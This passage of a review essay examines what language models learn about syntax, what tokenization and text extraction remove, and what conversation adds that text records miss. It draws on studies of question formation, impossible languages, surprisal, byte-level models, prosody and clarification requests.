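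Chomsky also argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would rule out the simpler word-order rule, yet they settle on the structural rule anyway, so they must be born with a bias towards it. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Other researchers have disputed how rare those sentences are.

### The String Statistics Strawman

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, argue that language models are the wrong kind of system to capture such structure. They say the models analyse "flattened" strings of words and estimate probabilities, whereas the human mind builds nested structures that determine meaning.

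The objection does apply to the simplest models of strings. Suppose four in five sentences of a language have the form "the man is tall" and the rest have the form "the man who is tall is happy", where each adjective is "tall" or "happy" with equal probability. A model that uses only the last two words makes the same prediction after "is tall" whether the phrase ends the main clause or the clause inside the subject. On average, "is tall" ends the sentence five times out of six and is followed by another "is" once. After "the man who is tall", the model would therefore stop with probability 5/6, leaving the sentence unfinished.

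A model that learned from the same strings but kept track of the open clause would give "is" a probability of 1 at that point, and it would still output only next-word probabilities. A memory of three words would also be enough for this tiny language, but the clause inside an English subject can be any length, so no fixed number of words is always enough.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the general form of the objection the "String Statistics Strawman". According to this objection, language is a system of structured rules, while language models are statistical models trained on strings. Since Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple string statistics cannot characterise such a system, the argument goes, language models cannot either.

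They reject the last step because a model trained on strings is not limited to representing strings. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sound patterns. Using probabilities does not rule out structure either, since a grammar can have nested phrases and assign a probability to each way of building them, as linguists' probabilistic grammars do. Futrell and Mahowald treat the lack of interaction in text training as a separate problem, which other kinds of training might fix.

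Their reply shows that a model trained on strings could learn structure. Experiments have to show whether real ones do.

### What probabilities reveal about grammar

A sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, like Chomsky's nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) predicted how a model's probabilities would behave if both grammar and meaning affect which sentences people write. They tested this on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair meant nearly the same thing, the differences in probability correlated with people's judgments. But probabilities did a poor job of separating unpaired grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as the theory predicted. A model's failure to give every grammatical sentence a high probability is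 therefore not evidence that it lacks grammar.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) traces several persistent errors on sentence pairs to a shallow statistic, the frequency of certain two-word sequences. In one test, the ungrammatical sentences began with sequences such as "What is" or "What could", while the correct ones had a noun after "What". The common opening made the wrong sentence more probable.

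### Question formation as an experiment

Question formation is also a good test of how a network generalises, because researchers can leave out of training the questions that distinguish the rules. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on 120,000 examples from a small artificial version of English. The networks learned to copy sentences and to turn some of them into questions. During training, they only copied sentences such as "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak". The researchers then had the networks turn these sentences into questions and checked which auxiliary verb came first.

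They trained each of six network designs 100 times on each of two versions of the language. Only one design strongly preferred the auxiliary of the main clause. Some of the others nearly always moved the first auxiliary, and some chose words that weren't in the sentence. All six did better when the language included agreement between subjects and verbs, which gives a further clue to the structure. Futrell and Mahowald describe the result as networks learning a word-order rule, but this leaves out the design that mostly favoured the main clause's auxiliary.

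In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 100,000 examples of the same kind, using five training objectives, and found that the objective made a large difference. On the withheld questions, a network that followed the word-order rule would score 0%, and one that followed the structural rule would score 100%. Networks trained to predict every token, in the statement as well as the question, averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Networks trained only to produce the question did much worse. A recurrent network showed the same difference.

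Ahuja and colleagues propose an explanation based on simplicity. Moving the first auxiliary is the simpler rule if forming questions is the only task. But a network that predicts whole sentences must also handle things like agreement, and one nested grammar may cover everything more simply than a separate word-order rule for each. In support, they found a case where the word-order grammar was the simpler account of the data, and there the transformers did not learn the structural rule.

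Next-token prediction, which critics blame for tying models to surface order, was therefore the objective that most reliably led to the structural rule. This doesn't show how children learn it. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on the kind of speech children hear, and found that they generalised by word order and by the identity of particular words, which people do not do. Changing the architecture may help. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) found that transformers with a built-in stack, a form of memory suited to nested material, had a much stronger tendency to generalise by structural rules than standard ones.

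### Looking inside the networks

A network could form a correct question through a shortcut that happens to work, so researchers also examine how networks produce their answers. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training, when it chose the right auxiliary for only 30% of the withheld questions, and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. The network scored 100% with one subset of heads left on and 0% with another, which are the scores that the structural rule and the word-order rule, respectively, would produce.

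Both subsets remained in the network to the end of training, although its overall behaviour moved towards the structural rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the structural rule could explain, they could no longer find the word-order subset. A network can thus contain both rules, and the training data affect whether the wrong one remains.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used attention to predict how networks would handle new kinds of sentence. Some networks had attention heads that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network wrote the question, even on ordinary sentences where both rules give the same answer. Those networks usually followed the structural rule on the new kinds of sentence. This correlation is weaker evidence about the mechanism than evidence from removing heads.

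These networks are tiny and their languages are artificial. Futrell and Mahowald point to similar causal tests on models trained on real text. Some of those tests revealed grammatical representations that generalise across languages. They also accept that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong and will probably never look like a diagram from a syntax textbook.

### Impossible languages

Critics also object that language models can learn languages that people can't. Many linguists think people cannot naturally acquire a language whose rules depend on counting words, and call such languages impossible. If a model learns them as easily as English, it can't explain why human languages have the forms they do.

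In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on "impossible" languages made by altering English. Some had their words shuffled or reversed. Another replaced the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural with a marker four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". Its comparison language put the marker right after the verb. Every impossible language was harder to learn than its comparison language, although the differences were very small when the marker was placed by counting.

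They also tested how the networks handled the marker. They ran a network on two phrases that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, then copied part of its internal activity from the plural run into the singular one. If the network switched to the plural marker, the copied activity must have carried the subject's number. The networks for the normal and the counting languages all tracked the subject in the same way, though the normal one learned to do so earlier. The experiment shows that the networks track agreement, but not that they handle nested clauses, because the subjects and verbs were in the same positions in every test phrase.

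Bowers and Mitchell draw the opposite conclusion from the same results in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They point out that several impossible languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and that randomly shuffled text is hard because it has no pattern to learn.

Hunter argues that the experiment made the wrong comparison. Placing a marker right after the verb hardly requires any knowledge of phrases, so comparing it with a counting rule mainly tests whether a nearby marker is easier to learn than a distant one. A better test would put both markers at a distance:

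- a counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", with the marker four words after the verb;
- a structural rule gives "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", with the marker after the verb's object.

If networks learned the structural version more easily, that would be evidence of a human-like bias. Hunter acknowledges that such a language would be hard to build automatically, partly because linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences.

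Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages, with six alterations of each. GPT-2 found the real language easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It usually found the real language harder than a version with every sentence reversed, but reversing a whole sentence keeps every phrase together, so that comparison is weak evidence about whether a network uses phrases. The results may also depend on the setup, because Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used other training settings. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 learned real languages better than their own altered versions in most cases, but that real languages as a group were no easier than impossible ones.

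It is also unclear which grammatical rules people can learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. Bolhuis and colleagues cite experiments in which impossible rules inhibited a brain network involved in language. Futrell and Mahowald reply that participants in one of those experiments learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

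On balance, GPT-2 has at most a weak bias toward human-like languages. This counts against using it to explain why languages have the forms they do, but not against its ability to learn existing languages.

### Using grammar and explaining it

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested a finished product, OpenAI's o3-mini, with 26 prompts about grammar. When asked for a sentence that broke a grammatical rule, the model gave "Who did who see?", which English speakers use. In another test it rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but rejected three of the five grammatical ones too, including "John likes Mary's picture of himself". Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model has not learned the structure of language, but acknowledge that their samples were small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

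Some of the prompts also asked for tree diagrams. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects that a five-year-old can speak fluently without being able to draw a tree or explain why a sentence is ungrammatical, so explaining grammar may be a separate skill from using it. Lupyan reports that models with only pretraining seem unable to make explicit judgments about grammar, and that the ability appears after a little further training, even when the training data contain no such judgments. Futrell and Mahowald tried one of Murphy's prompts on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and got the intended answer. That result covers only one prompt, but one model's failure in 2025 is also poor evidence of a permanent limit.

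### Surprisal and reading

Even if a one-way model can represent nested structure, people may process sentences differently. The most direct way to compare the model with people uses surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability given the words before it. This is the model's training loss for that word, in bits.

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that words with higher surprisal take longer to read. On Levy's account, a reader considers several possible interpretations of a sentence at once, and each new word makes some more likely and others less. The word's surprisal measures how much these likelihoods change.

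The theory predicts ordinary reading well. Nathaniel Smith and Levy found in 2013 that reading time rises with the logarithm of a word's improbability over a very wide range. A fall in probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 slows readers about as much as a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues later found that surprisal from language models predicted reading times in 11 languages. This is good evidence that readers use the words so far to anticipate the next one.

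But language models that predict text better can be worse models of how people read. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal from larger transformers matched human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. The larger models predicted rare words, such as names, too well because they had learned them from their enormous training text.

### Garden paths and looking back

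Surprisal does less well with garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell.

Suppose that, before reaching "fell", a reader gives the correct interpretation a probability of 1%, and that "fell" would follow 10% of the time if that interpretation were right. The probability of "fell" is then 0.1%, which gives a surprisal of about 10 bits. In the clearer sentence "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", the probability would be 10% and the surprisal about 3.3 bits. If each extra bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time, the garden path would slow the reader by only about 27 milliseconds.

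Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen showed in 2021 that surprisal from language models correctly predicts that readers slow down at garden paths but greatly underestimates how much. A larger study by Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues in 2024 confirmed this and found that surprisal also failed to predict which kinds of garden path were hardest. One explanation is that readers commit to a single interpretation and have to rebuild it when it fails, which takes more work than shifting probability between interpretations they already have in mind.

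Skilled readers also look back, in about one eye movement in ten. In 1982, Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him". Many readers who had trouble at "seems" returned to the ambiguous words. In 2014, Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues hid each word after people had read it, so they couldn't reread it, and comprehension fell.

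At each new token, a transformer's attention can draw on every earlier token in the context, which no human memory could do. But the causal mask prevents the network from revising its representations of earlier words in light of later ones, so any reinterpretation has to happen at the later positions. Surprisal gives a single estimate of each word's processing difficulty and leaves out the time a reader spends going back over earlier text.

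Psycholinguists disagree about what it proves when a language model's predictions match people's reading times. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Nair and Phillips accept that language models are useful for estimating how hard a word will be to process, but see this as a separate project from working out the mental steps by which people understand a sentence. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can be informative even if it works differently, just as scientists who study dolphins could learn about catching prey from sharks.

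The reading studies support a limited kind of one-way processing. People anticipate words as they read from left to right, but they also revise their interpretation and go back to earlier text if it is still visible. Listeners can't go back to a sound that has ended, so they have to rely on memory or ask the speaker to repeat it.

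## What is lost when language is written down and cut into tokens?

"You're leaving already" is a question if the speaker's voice rises at the end and a statement if it falls. Writing replaces the rise with a question mark. Software then splits the sentence into tokens and gives each one a code number that doesn't show its spelling. Each conversion discards something, and a text model can use only what remains. The effect of tokenization is easier to measure, because researchers can train similar models with and without tokens.

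### How byte-pair merging builds a vocabulary

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. A language model could use the 256 byte values as its vocabulary, but the sequences would be long and take a lot of computation to process. Most developers shorten them with byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method learns chunks of words from how often they occur.

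The method starts with single bytes as tokens. The software counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text and makes the most frequent pair a new token. It replaces the pair with the new token everywhere, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Suppose the sample is "cat cat cat hat hat sat", ignoring spaces.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | Words afterwards | Tokens in the sample |
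|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | c-a-t, h-a-t, s-a-t | 18 |
| 1 | a + t | 6 | c-at, h-at, s-at | 12 |
| 2 | c + at | 3 | cat, h-at, s-at | 9 |
| 3 | h + at | 2 | cat, hat, s-at | 7 |

The network receives only each token's number in the vocabulary. If the letters a, c, h, s and t are numbered 1 to 5, then "at" is 6, "cat" is 7 and "hat" is 8. After step 1, all three words end in token 6, so their rhyme can be seen in the numbers. After step 3, "cat" and "hat" are single tokens, and the two letters and the sound they share can't be worked out from the numbers 7 and 8.

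Real vocabularies result from many thousands of such merges. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary has 248,320 entries and that its tokens average 4.35 bytes of English. Merging favours frequent sequences, so rare ones stay in small pieces. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that ordinary English text averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings only 1.9. A network therefore gets the spelling of random strings more directly than that of common words.

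### Spelling and rhyme

A network can still learn a token's spelling from texts that spell words out, but this knowledge is patchy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) asked small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, to count letters. They were right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", whatever the word.

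Larger models do better. By November 2025, the leading ones could say how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", a question famous because earlier models got it wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows the same models failing on misspelled and made-up words, and presents evidence that developers had trained some models on the strawberry question. The failures are a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show how often the models fail.

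A model that reasons before it answers can write the word out one letter at a time and then count the letters, since single letters are also in its vocabulary. Merging therefore makes letter-level tasks slower and less reliable, but not impossible. Some of these tasks have practical uses. *SubTokenTest* (2026) includes reading tables, where tokens don't line up with the cells and a model can misidentify the column an entry belongs to.

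Rhyme and metre depend on sound, which spelling shows imperfectly: "though" and "rough" end in the same letters but don't rhyme. Merging letters into tokens can make rhyme and metre harder to learn. The *Ashaar* project (2023), which built a system for Arabic poetry, found that word pieces usually worked badly for verse and retrained its model on single characters. English models, however, have had little trouble producing rhyme. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 3,700 by people and found that the GPT poems relied heavily on rhyme, four-line stanzas and iambic metre. A network can learn that "cat" and "hat" rhyme because poets put them at the ends of paired lines, but it should have more trouble with words that poets rarely rhyme.

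### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models skip the merging and use the 256 byte values directly, which makes sequences longer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token English sentence that becomes 1,000 bytes. Attention scores pairs of positions, so a sequence five times as long has about 25 times as many pairs to score.

Some designs reduce this computation by grouping the bytes again inside the network. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict. The model can therefore process a predictable stretch as one long group and use more computation where the text is harder to predict. It was the first byte-level model to match token-based ones at scale, in tests with up to 8 billion parameters.

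H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns during training where to cut text into chunks. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) explains the steps. A small network reads the bytes and estimates the probability of a chunk boundary at each position. The main network then processes one unit per chunk, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. If chunks average three bytes and the model groups those chunks in threes, the main network's sequence is one ninth as long as the byte sequence.

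H-Net did better than standard token-based models in its developers' tests. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) adapted it to Persian in *H-Net++*, which compressed text 12% better than a token-based GPT-2. The chunks it learned often matched the meaningful parts of Persian words, although nobody had marked those parts in the training text.

Later comparisons are less favourable to bytes. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on bytes, with no built-in grouping. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters in words, the byte models scored over 99% at every size from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, while the token models scored 70% to 81%. The byte models also predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. Running text through a token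 model's layers four times closed most of the gap in prediction. Much of the byte models' advantage outside spelling therefore came from doing more computation per word.

These byte models also learned their own ways of grouping bytes. When one copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers drew mostly on a few positions near the ends of the words.

In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained a byte model and a token model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model needed 4.9% more bits to encode each byte of prose and 9.3% more for code. It scored 53.7% on a test of letter manipulation, compared with 40.0% for the token model, but only 7.0% on a test of factual recall, compared with 16.5%. They trained each model only once, at one size, so larger models might compare differently.

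Bits per byte, the usual measure for such comparisons, can also mislead. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that it favours some vocabularies even when the models have learned nothing. An untrained byte model that treats all 256 values as equally likely needs 8 bits per byte. An untrained token model with 65,536 equally likely tokens needs 16 bits per token, and if its tokens average four bytes, that is only 4 bits per byte, which makes it look twice as good. Among trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only a weak link between bits per byte and scores on grammar, mathematics and programming. The letter tests are therefore firmer evidence than the small differences in prediction.

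Zhang and colleagues converted an existing model, Qwen3.8-27B, instead of training a new one. They cut its vocabulary to 384 entries, kept the rest of the network and continued training on bytes. On several tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the difference from the original was too small to detect, but the converted model scored 4 to 6 points lower on a few others. Without hidden reasoning, its CUTE score rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. It produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed, and it was less accurate about how Chinese characters are pronounced, because the bytes that identify a character don't encode its sound.

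All of these models drop the learned vocabulary but still treat text as a one-way sequence of bytes. They recover the spelling that merging hides, but not anything that was missing from the text.

### White space in poems

A string can represent the layout of a poem, since spaces and line breaks have codes of their own. Much of it disappears before training, however, when software extracts text from web pages. Consider this small poem:

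```
the gate
        swings
   and swings
```

A web page that doesn't specify the spacing will display the line of poetry as "the gate swings and swings", because HTML collapses white space by default, as *Poetry HTML Typesetting* notes. Web designers can preserve the spacing, but a program that extracts the page's text may ignore their methods.

For *so much depends / upon / a whitespace* (2025), Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues collected 19,000 published poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. In a sample of these poems, 42.5% had lines that also appear in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The researchers then compared the output of several extraction methods with images of the originals for 76 poems. The table shows how often three of the methods preserved each feature, as a percentage.

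| Feature | resiliparse | trafilatura | Claude Sonnet 4, reading an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 63 | 34 | 72 |
| Blank lines | 72 | 0 | 57 |
| Indentation | 48 | 0 | 38 |
| Spaces within a line | 46 | 0 | 42 |

Developers have used both resiliparse and trafilatura to build training collections. Trafilatura keeps white space only where it detects computer code. That makes sense for Python, where indentation changes what a program does, but it also removes the indentation from poems.

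GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never indented lines in their own poems unless the prompt asked for creative spacing. When asked, they indented more than the published free verse did. Extraction software may be part of the reason they default to plain layouts, though Bhyravajjula and colleagues did not test this. Similarly, *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) found that models writing Korean poems kept closer to standard spacing than poets did.

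Researchers sometimes remove layout themselves. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* collected 4,539 AI-generated poems and 1,513 human ones, but standardised the white space in the AI poems and removed their dashes, so its results can't show how the models used white space or dashes.

### What the voice adds

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, timing and pauses of speech, and the stress on particular words. Some of it is predictable from the words, since most people reading a sentence aloud will slow down at the end and stress roughly the same words. Leaving prosody out of writing therefore loses information only where the words don't determine it.

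Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, measured how well the way words are spoken can be predicted from the text. They used 585 hours of English audiobooks and software that located each word in the recordings. For every word they measured loudness, duration per syllable, the pause that followed, the pitch around the stressed syllable, and prominence, a combined measure of how much the word stands out. They then trained language models to predict these measurements from the text, and compared the remaining uncertainty with the uncertainty without the text.

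The difference is called mutual information. Suppose half the sentences in a recording end with a rise in pitch, so the uncertainty about the ending is 1 bit. If a reader can guess the ending correctly from the words nine times out of ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The table gives Wolf and colleagues' results in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

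| Feature | From the word alone | From the word and earlier text | From the whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pause after the word | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Prominence | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Duration | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pitch | 9.14 | 10.90 | 10.96 |

The text carried the least information about loudness. It appears to carry far more about pitch than about any other feature, but this is partly because the researchers recorded pitch as a curve using eight numbers and each other feature as a single number. Of the single-number features, duration and prominence were the most predictable from the text. These amounts can't be expressed as percentages of a total, because a continuous quantity such as loudness has no fixed total of information. Even when given the whole passage, the models could not fully predict the prosody.

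Later words helped predict loudness, duration and pauses, so a system that reads a text aloud without looking ahead has less information for predicting them. Some of this help may have come from upcoming commas and full stops, which were available only to the models given the whole passage. Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, removed the punctuation from the same audiobooks and varied the amount of surrounding text. For pitch, loudness and prominence, the models benefited from roughly three to eight earlier words but only one or two later ones.

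Audiobooks probably make prosody look more predictable from the words than it is in conversation. As Regev and colleagues point out, the books were written for silent readers, so everything necessary had to be in the words. In conversation, a speaker can convey part of the message by voice.

*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on recordings of sentences from television comedies and podcasts with models trained on transcripts of the same sentences. The recordings carried more than ten times as much information as the transcripts about whether a sentence was sarcastic and what emotion it expressed. For example, "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone. The recordings carried only 2.4 times as much information about whether a sentence was a question, since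 English word order often marks questions.

The ratio for sarcasm is large partly because a single written sentence contains little information about it. The voice added 0.20 bits about sarcasm, less than the 0.38 bits it added about questions. Earlier sentences would help a reader detect sarcasm, and the transcript models were versions of GPT-2, which are weak by current standards. The experiment shows that the voice adds information to a single sentence, but not how much a strong model would miss from the transcript of a whole conversation.

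Futrell and Mahowald reply that people underestimate how rich text is. Models train on messages and web posts as well as books and news, and much of this informal writing approximates live conversation, using emoji and other cues in place of tone of voice. Yadavalli and colleagues also describe commas, question marks, italics and emoji as ways of recovering what writing loses. Regev and colleagues had to remove punctuation to get a fair measurement, which supports the point. Futrell and Mahowald still want researchers to work on audio.

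Their reply is convincing for text that people wrote themselves. A person who types "great" can add an emoji to show that they mean the opposite. But writers choose these cues, whereas a voice can also reveal hesitation or annoyance that the speaker would rather hide. The reply is weaker for transcribed speech, because transcripts of phone calls don't include emoji. If a company's software turns a customer's call into text before a language model receives it, the model has only the words. Some newer models take in audio directly, so they don't need a transcript.

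## What does conversation involve that a record of turns leaves out?

A recording can capture a speaker's tone of voice, but a conversation also depends on what the listener does while the speaker is talking. Listeners nod, say "mm-hm", look puzzled or break in with a question, and the speaker adjusts. A text model receives a series of finished messages, which leave most of this out.

### Speaking and listening as one activity

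The psychologist Herbert Clark compared conversation to playing a duet. In *Using Language* (1996), he argued that speaking and listening are parts of a joint activity that neither person can carry out alone. They work together to extend their common ground, meaning what each takes the other to know and accept.

In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people establish common ground in conversation. What a speaker says becomes common ground only when both people have enough evidence that the listener understood it. Suppose Ana says "Let's meet at the bank at six." If Ben asks "Which bank?", the plan isn't common ground yet. If he says "I'll bring the forms", he shows, without saying so, that he has understood. People want more evidence when more is at stake. They may let a misheard joke go, but they will repeat a phone number back digit by digit.

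Clark and Brennan also compared means of communication by what each one allows.

| | Hear each other | Receive words as the other produces them | Send signals at the same time | Look back over earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Telephone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Live typing between two screens | no | yes | no | yes |
| Letters and email | no | no | no | yes |

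They argued that people build common ground in whatever way takes the least combined effort, so the method changes with the medium. Getting an answer to "Which bank?" takes a second face to face but could take a week by letter, so letter writers try to leave nothing unclear. By these criteria, typing to a chatbot is closer to email than to talk, since the model receives each message only after the user has sent it.

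Language model researchers often use the word "interactive" more loosely. In *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define interaction as a loop in which a model observes, acts and receives feedback from people, databases, tools or an environment. A chatbot fits that definition even if it never checks what its user meant.

### Predicting the end of a turn

In 1974, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson proposed a short set of rules for who speaks next. At each point where a turn could end, the current speaker may already have chosen the next speaker, for instance by asking them a question. If not, anyone may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may go on. These rules lead people to talk mostly one at a time, with short gaps and brief overlaps.

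Tanya Stivers and colleagues tested this in 2009 by timing the answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives their average gap as 208 milliseconds, with a range from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer estimate from 24 languages, which averages 59 milliseconds. Some communities take longer. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of about 750 milliseconds between question and answer in 62 examples from Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia.

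These gaps are too short for people to wait for the end of a turn before planning a reply. Planning even a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, according to *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*. Planning a sentence takes well over a second, while the average turn lasts just under two, according to Stephen Levinson in *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. Someone who starts a one-word answer after 200 milliseconds must have begun planning it at least 400 milliseconds before the other person finished. For a full sentence, planning has to begin at least 800 milliseconds before the end, when a two-second turn is little more than half over. Listeners therefore have to predict what the speaker will say and when the turn will end. A chatbot doesn't need to predict the end of a turn, because the user presses a key to send the message and the software adds a marker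 to show where it ends.

Listeners can also learn something from the length of a gap. In the recordings from ten languages, people confirmed what the questioner had said faster than they denied it. If Ana asks "Are you coming tonight?" and Ben hesitates, she may expect a "no" before he speaks. A transcript would contain his answer but not the hesitation. The signal is weaker in typed chat, where a slow reply may only mean slow typing.

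### Asking people to repeat themselves

When people mishear or misunderstand each other, they can stop and fix the problem, which researchers call repair. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, collected informal conversations among friends and family in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases in which a listener asked for a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. All 12 languages had the same three main types of request.

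| Type of request | Example | Usual response | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?" | Repeat what was said | 3.7 |
| About one part | "Who?" | Repeat or explain that part | 10.4 |
| A guess to confirm | "She had a boy?" | "Yeah" | 13.0 |

"Huh?", an open request, takes the least work for the person asking, but the other person has to work out what went wrong and usually say everything again. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to choose the most specific request they can. The probability of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had covered the words. The request and the response together were on average no longer than the turn that caused the trouble.

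This system for asking for clarification seems to be very widespread. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* lists 31 languages in which people use roughly the same short word to ask for clarification without specifying what the problem was.

### What listeners do to a story

Listeners affect what speakers say even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2000, Janet Bavelas, Linda Coates and Trudy Johnson paired up strangers and had one tell the other about a close call, such as a near accident. Attentive listeners nodded and said "mhm", and winced or gasped at the right moments. Other listeners had a distracting task, such as pressing a button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t".

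The distracted listeners responded less, and the biggest drop was in responses, such as a wince, that fitted a particular moment. Their narrators also told the stories worse, especially at what should have been the dramatic ending. A transcript of a narrator's words would show that the story was told badly but not why.

### How often text models check

Text models could still build common ground in writing. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people, using 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a charity donation. For each message that person sent, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I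 see" in the model's messages and the person's.

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain any of these. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. The supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models in 2%. In a third collection, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns, so the models' low rate doesn't by itself set them apart from people. But chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7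 times as many when a person played the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, and the human assistants in 5%.

Misunderstandings in these logs tended to come in runs. In Bing Chat, users tried to fix a misunderstanding in 8% of first messages, but after any message that did so, the next one did too 32% of the time.

The 2025 study also includes a benchmark of 1,740 real opening requests. For each one, a model has to choose whether to clarify, follow up or simply answer. The models averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed only an answer, but on only 2% of the others. The correct choices came from a program that forecasts what the user will do next, and its forecasts were only modestly better than chance. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only requests where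 the forecast had proved right and the program was most confident. They also used the forecasts to decide when to tell a small Llama model to ask a question, and its score rose to 54%.

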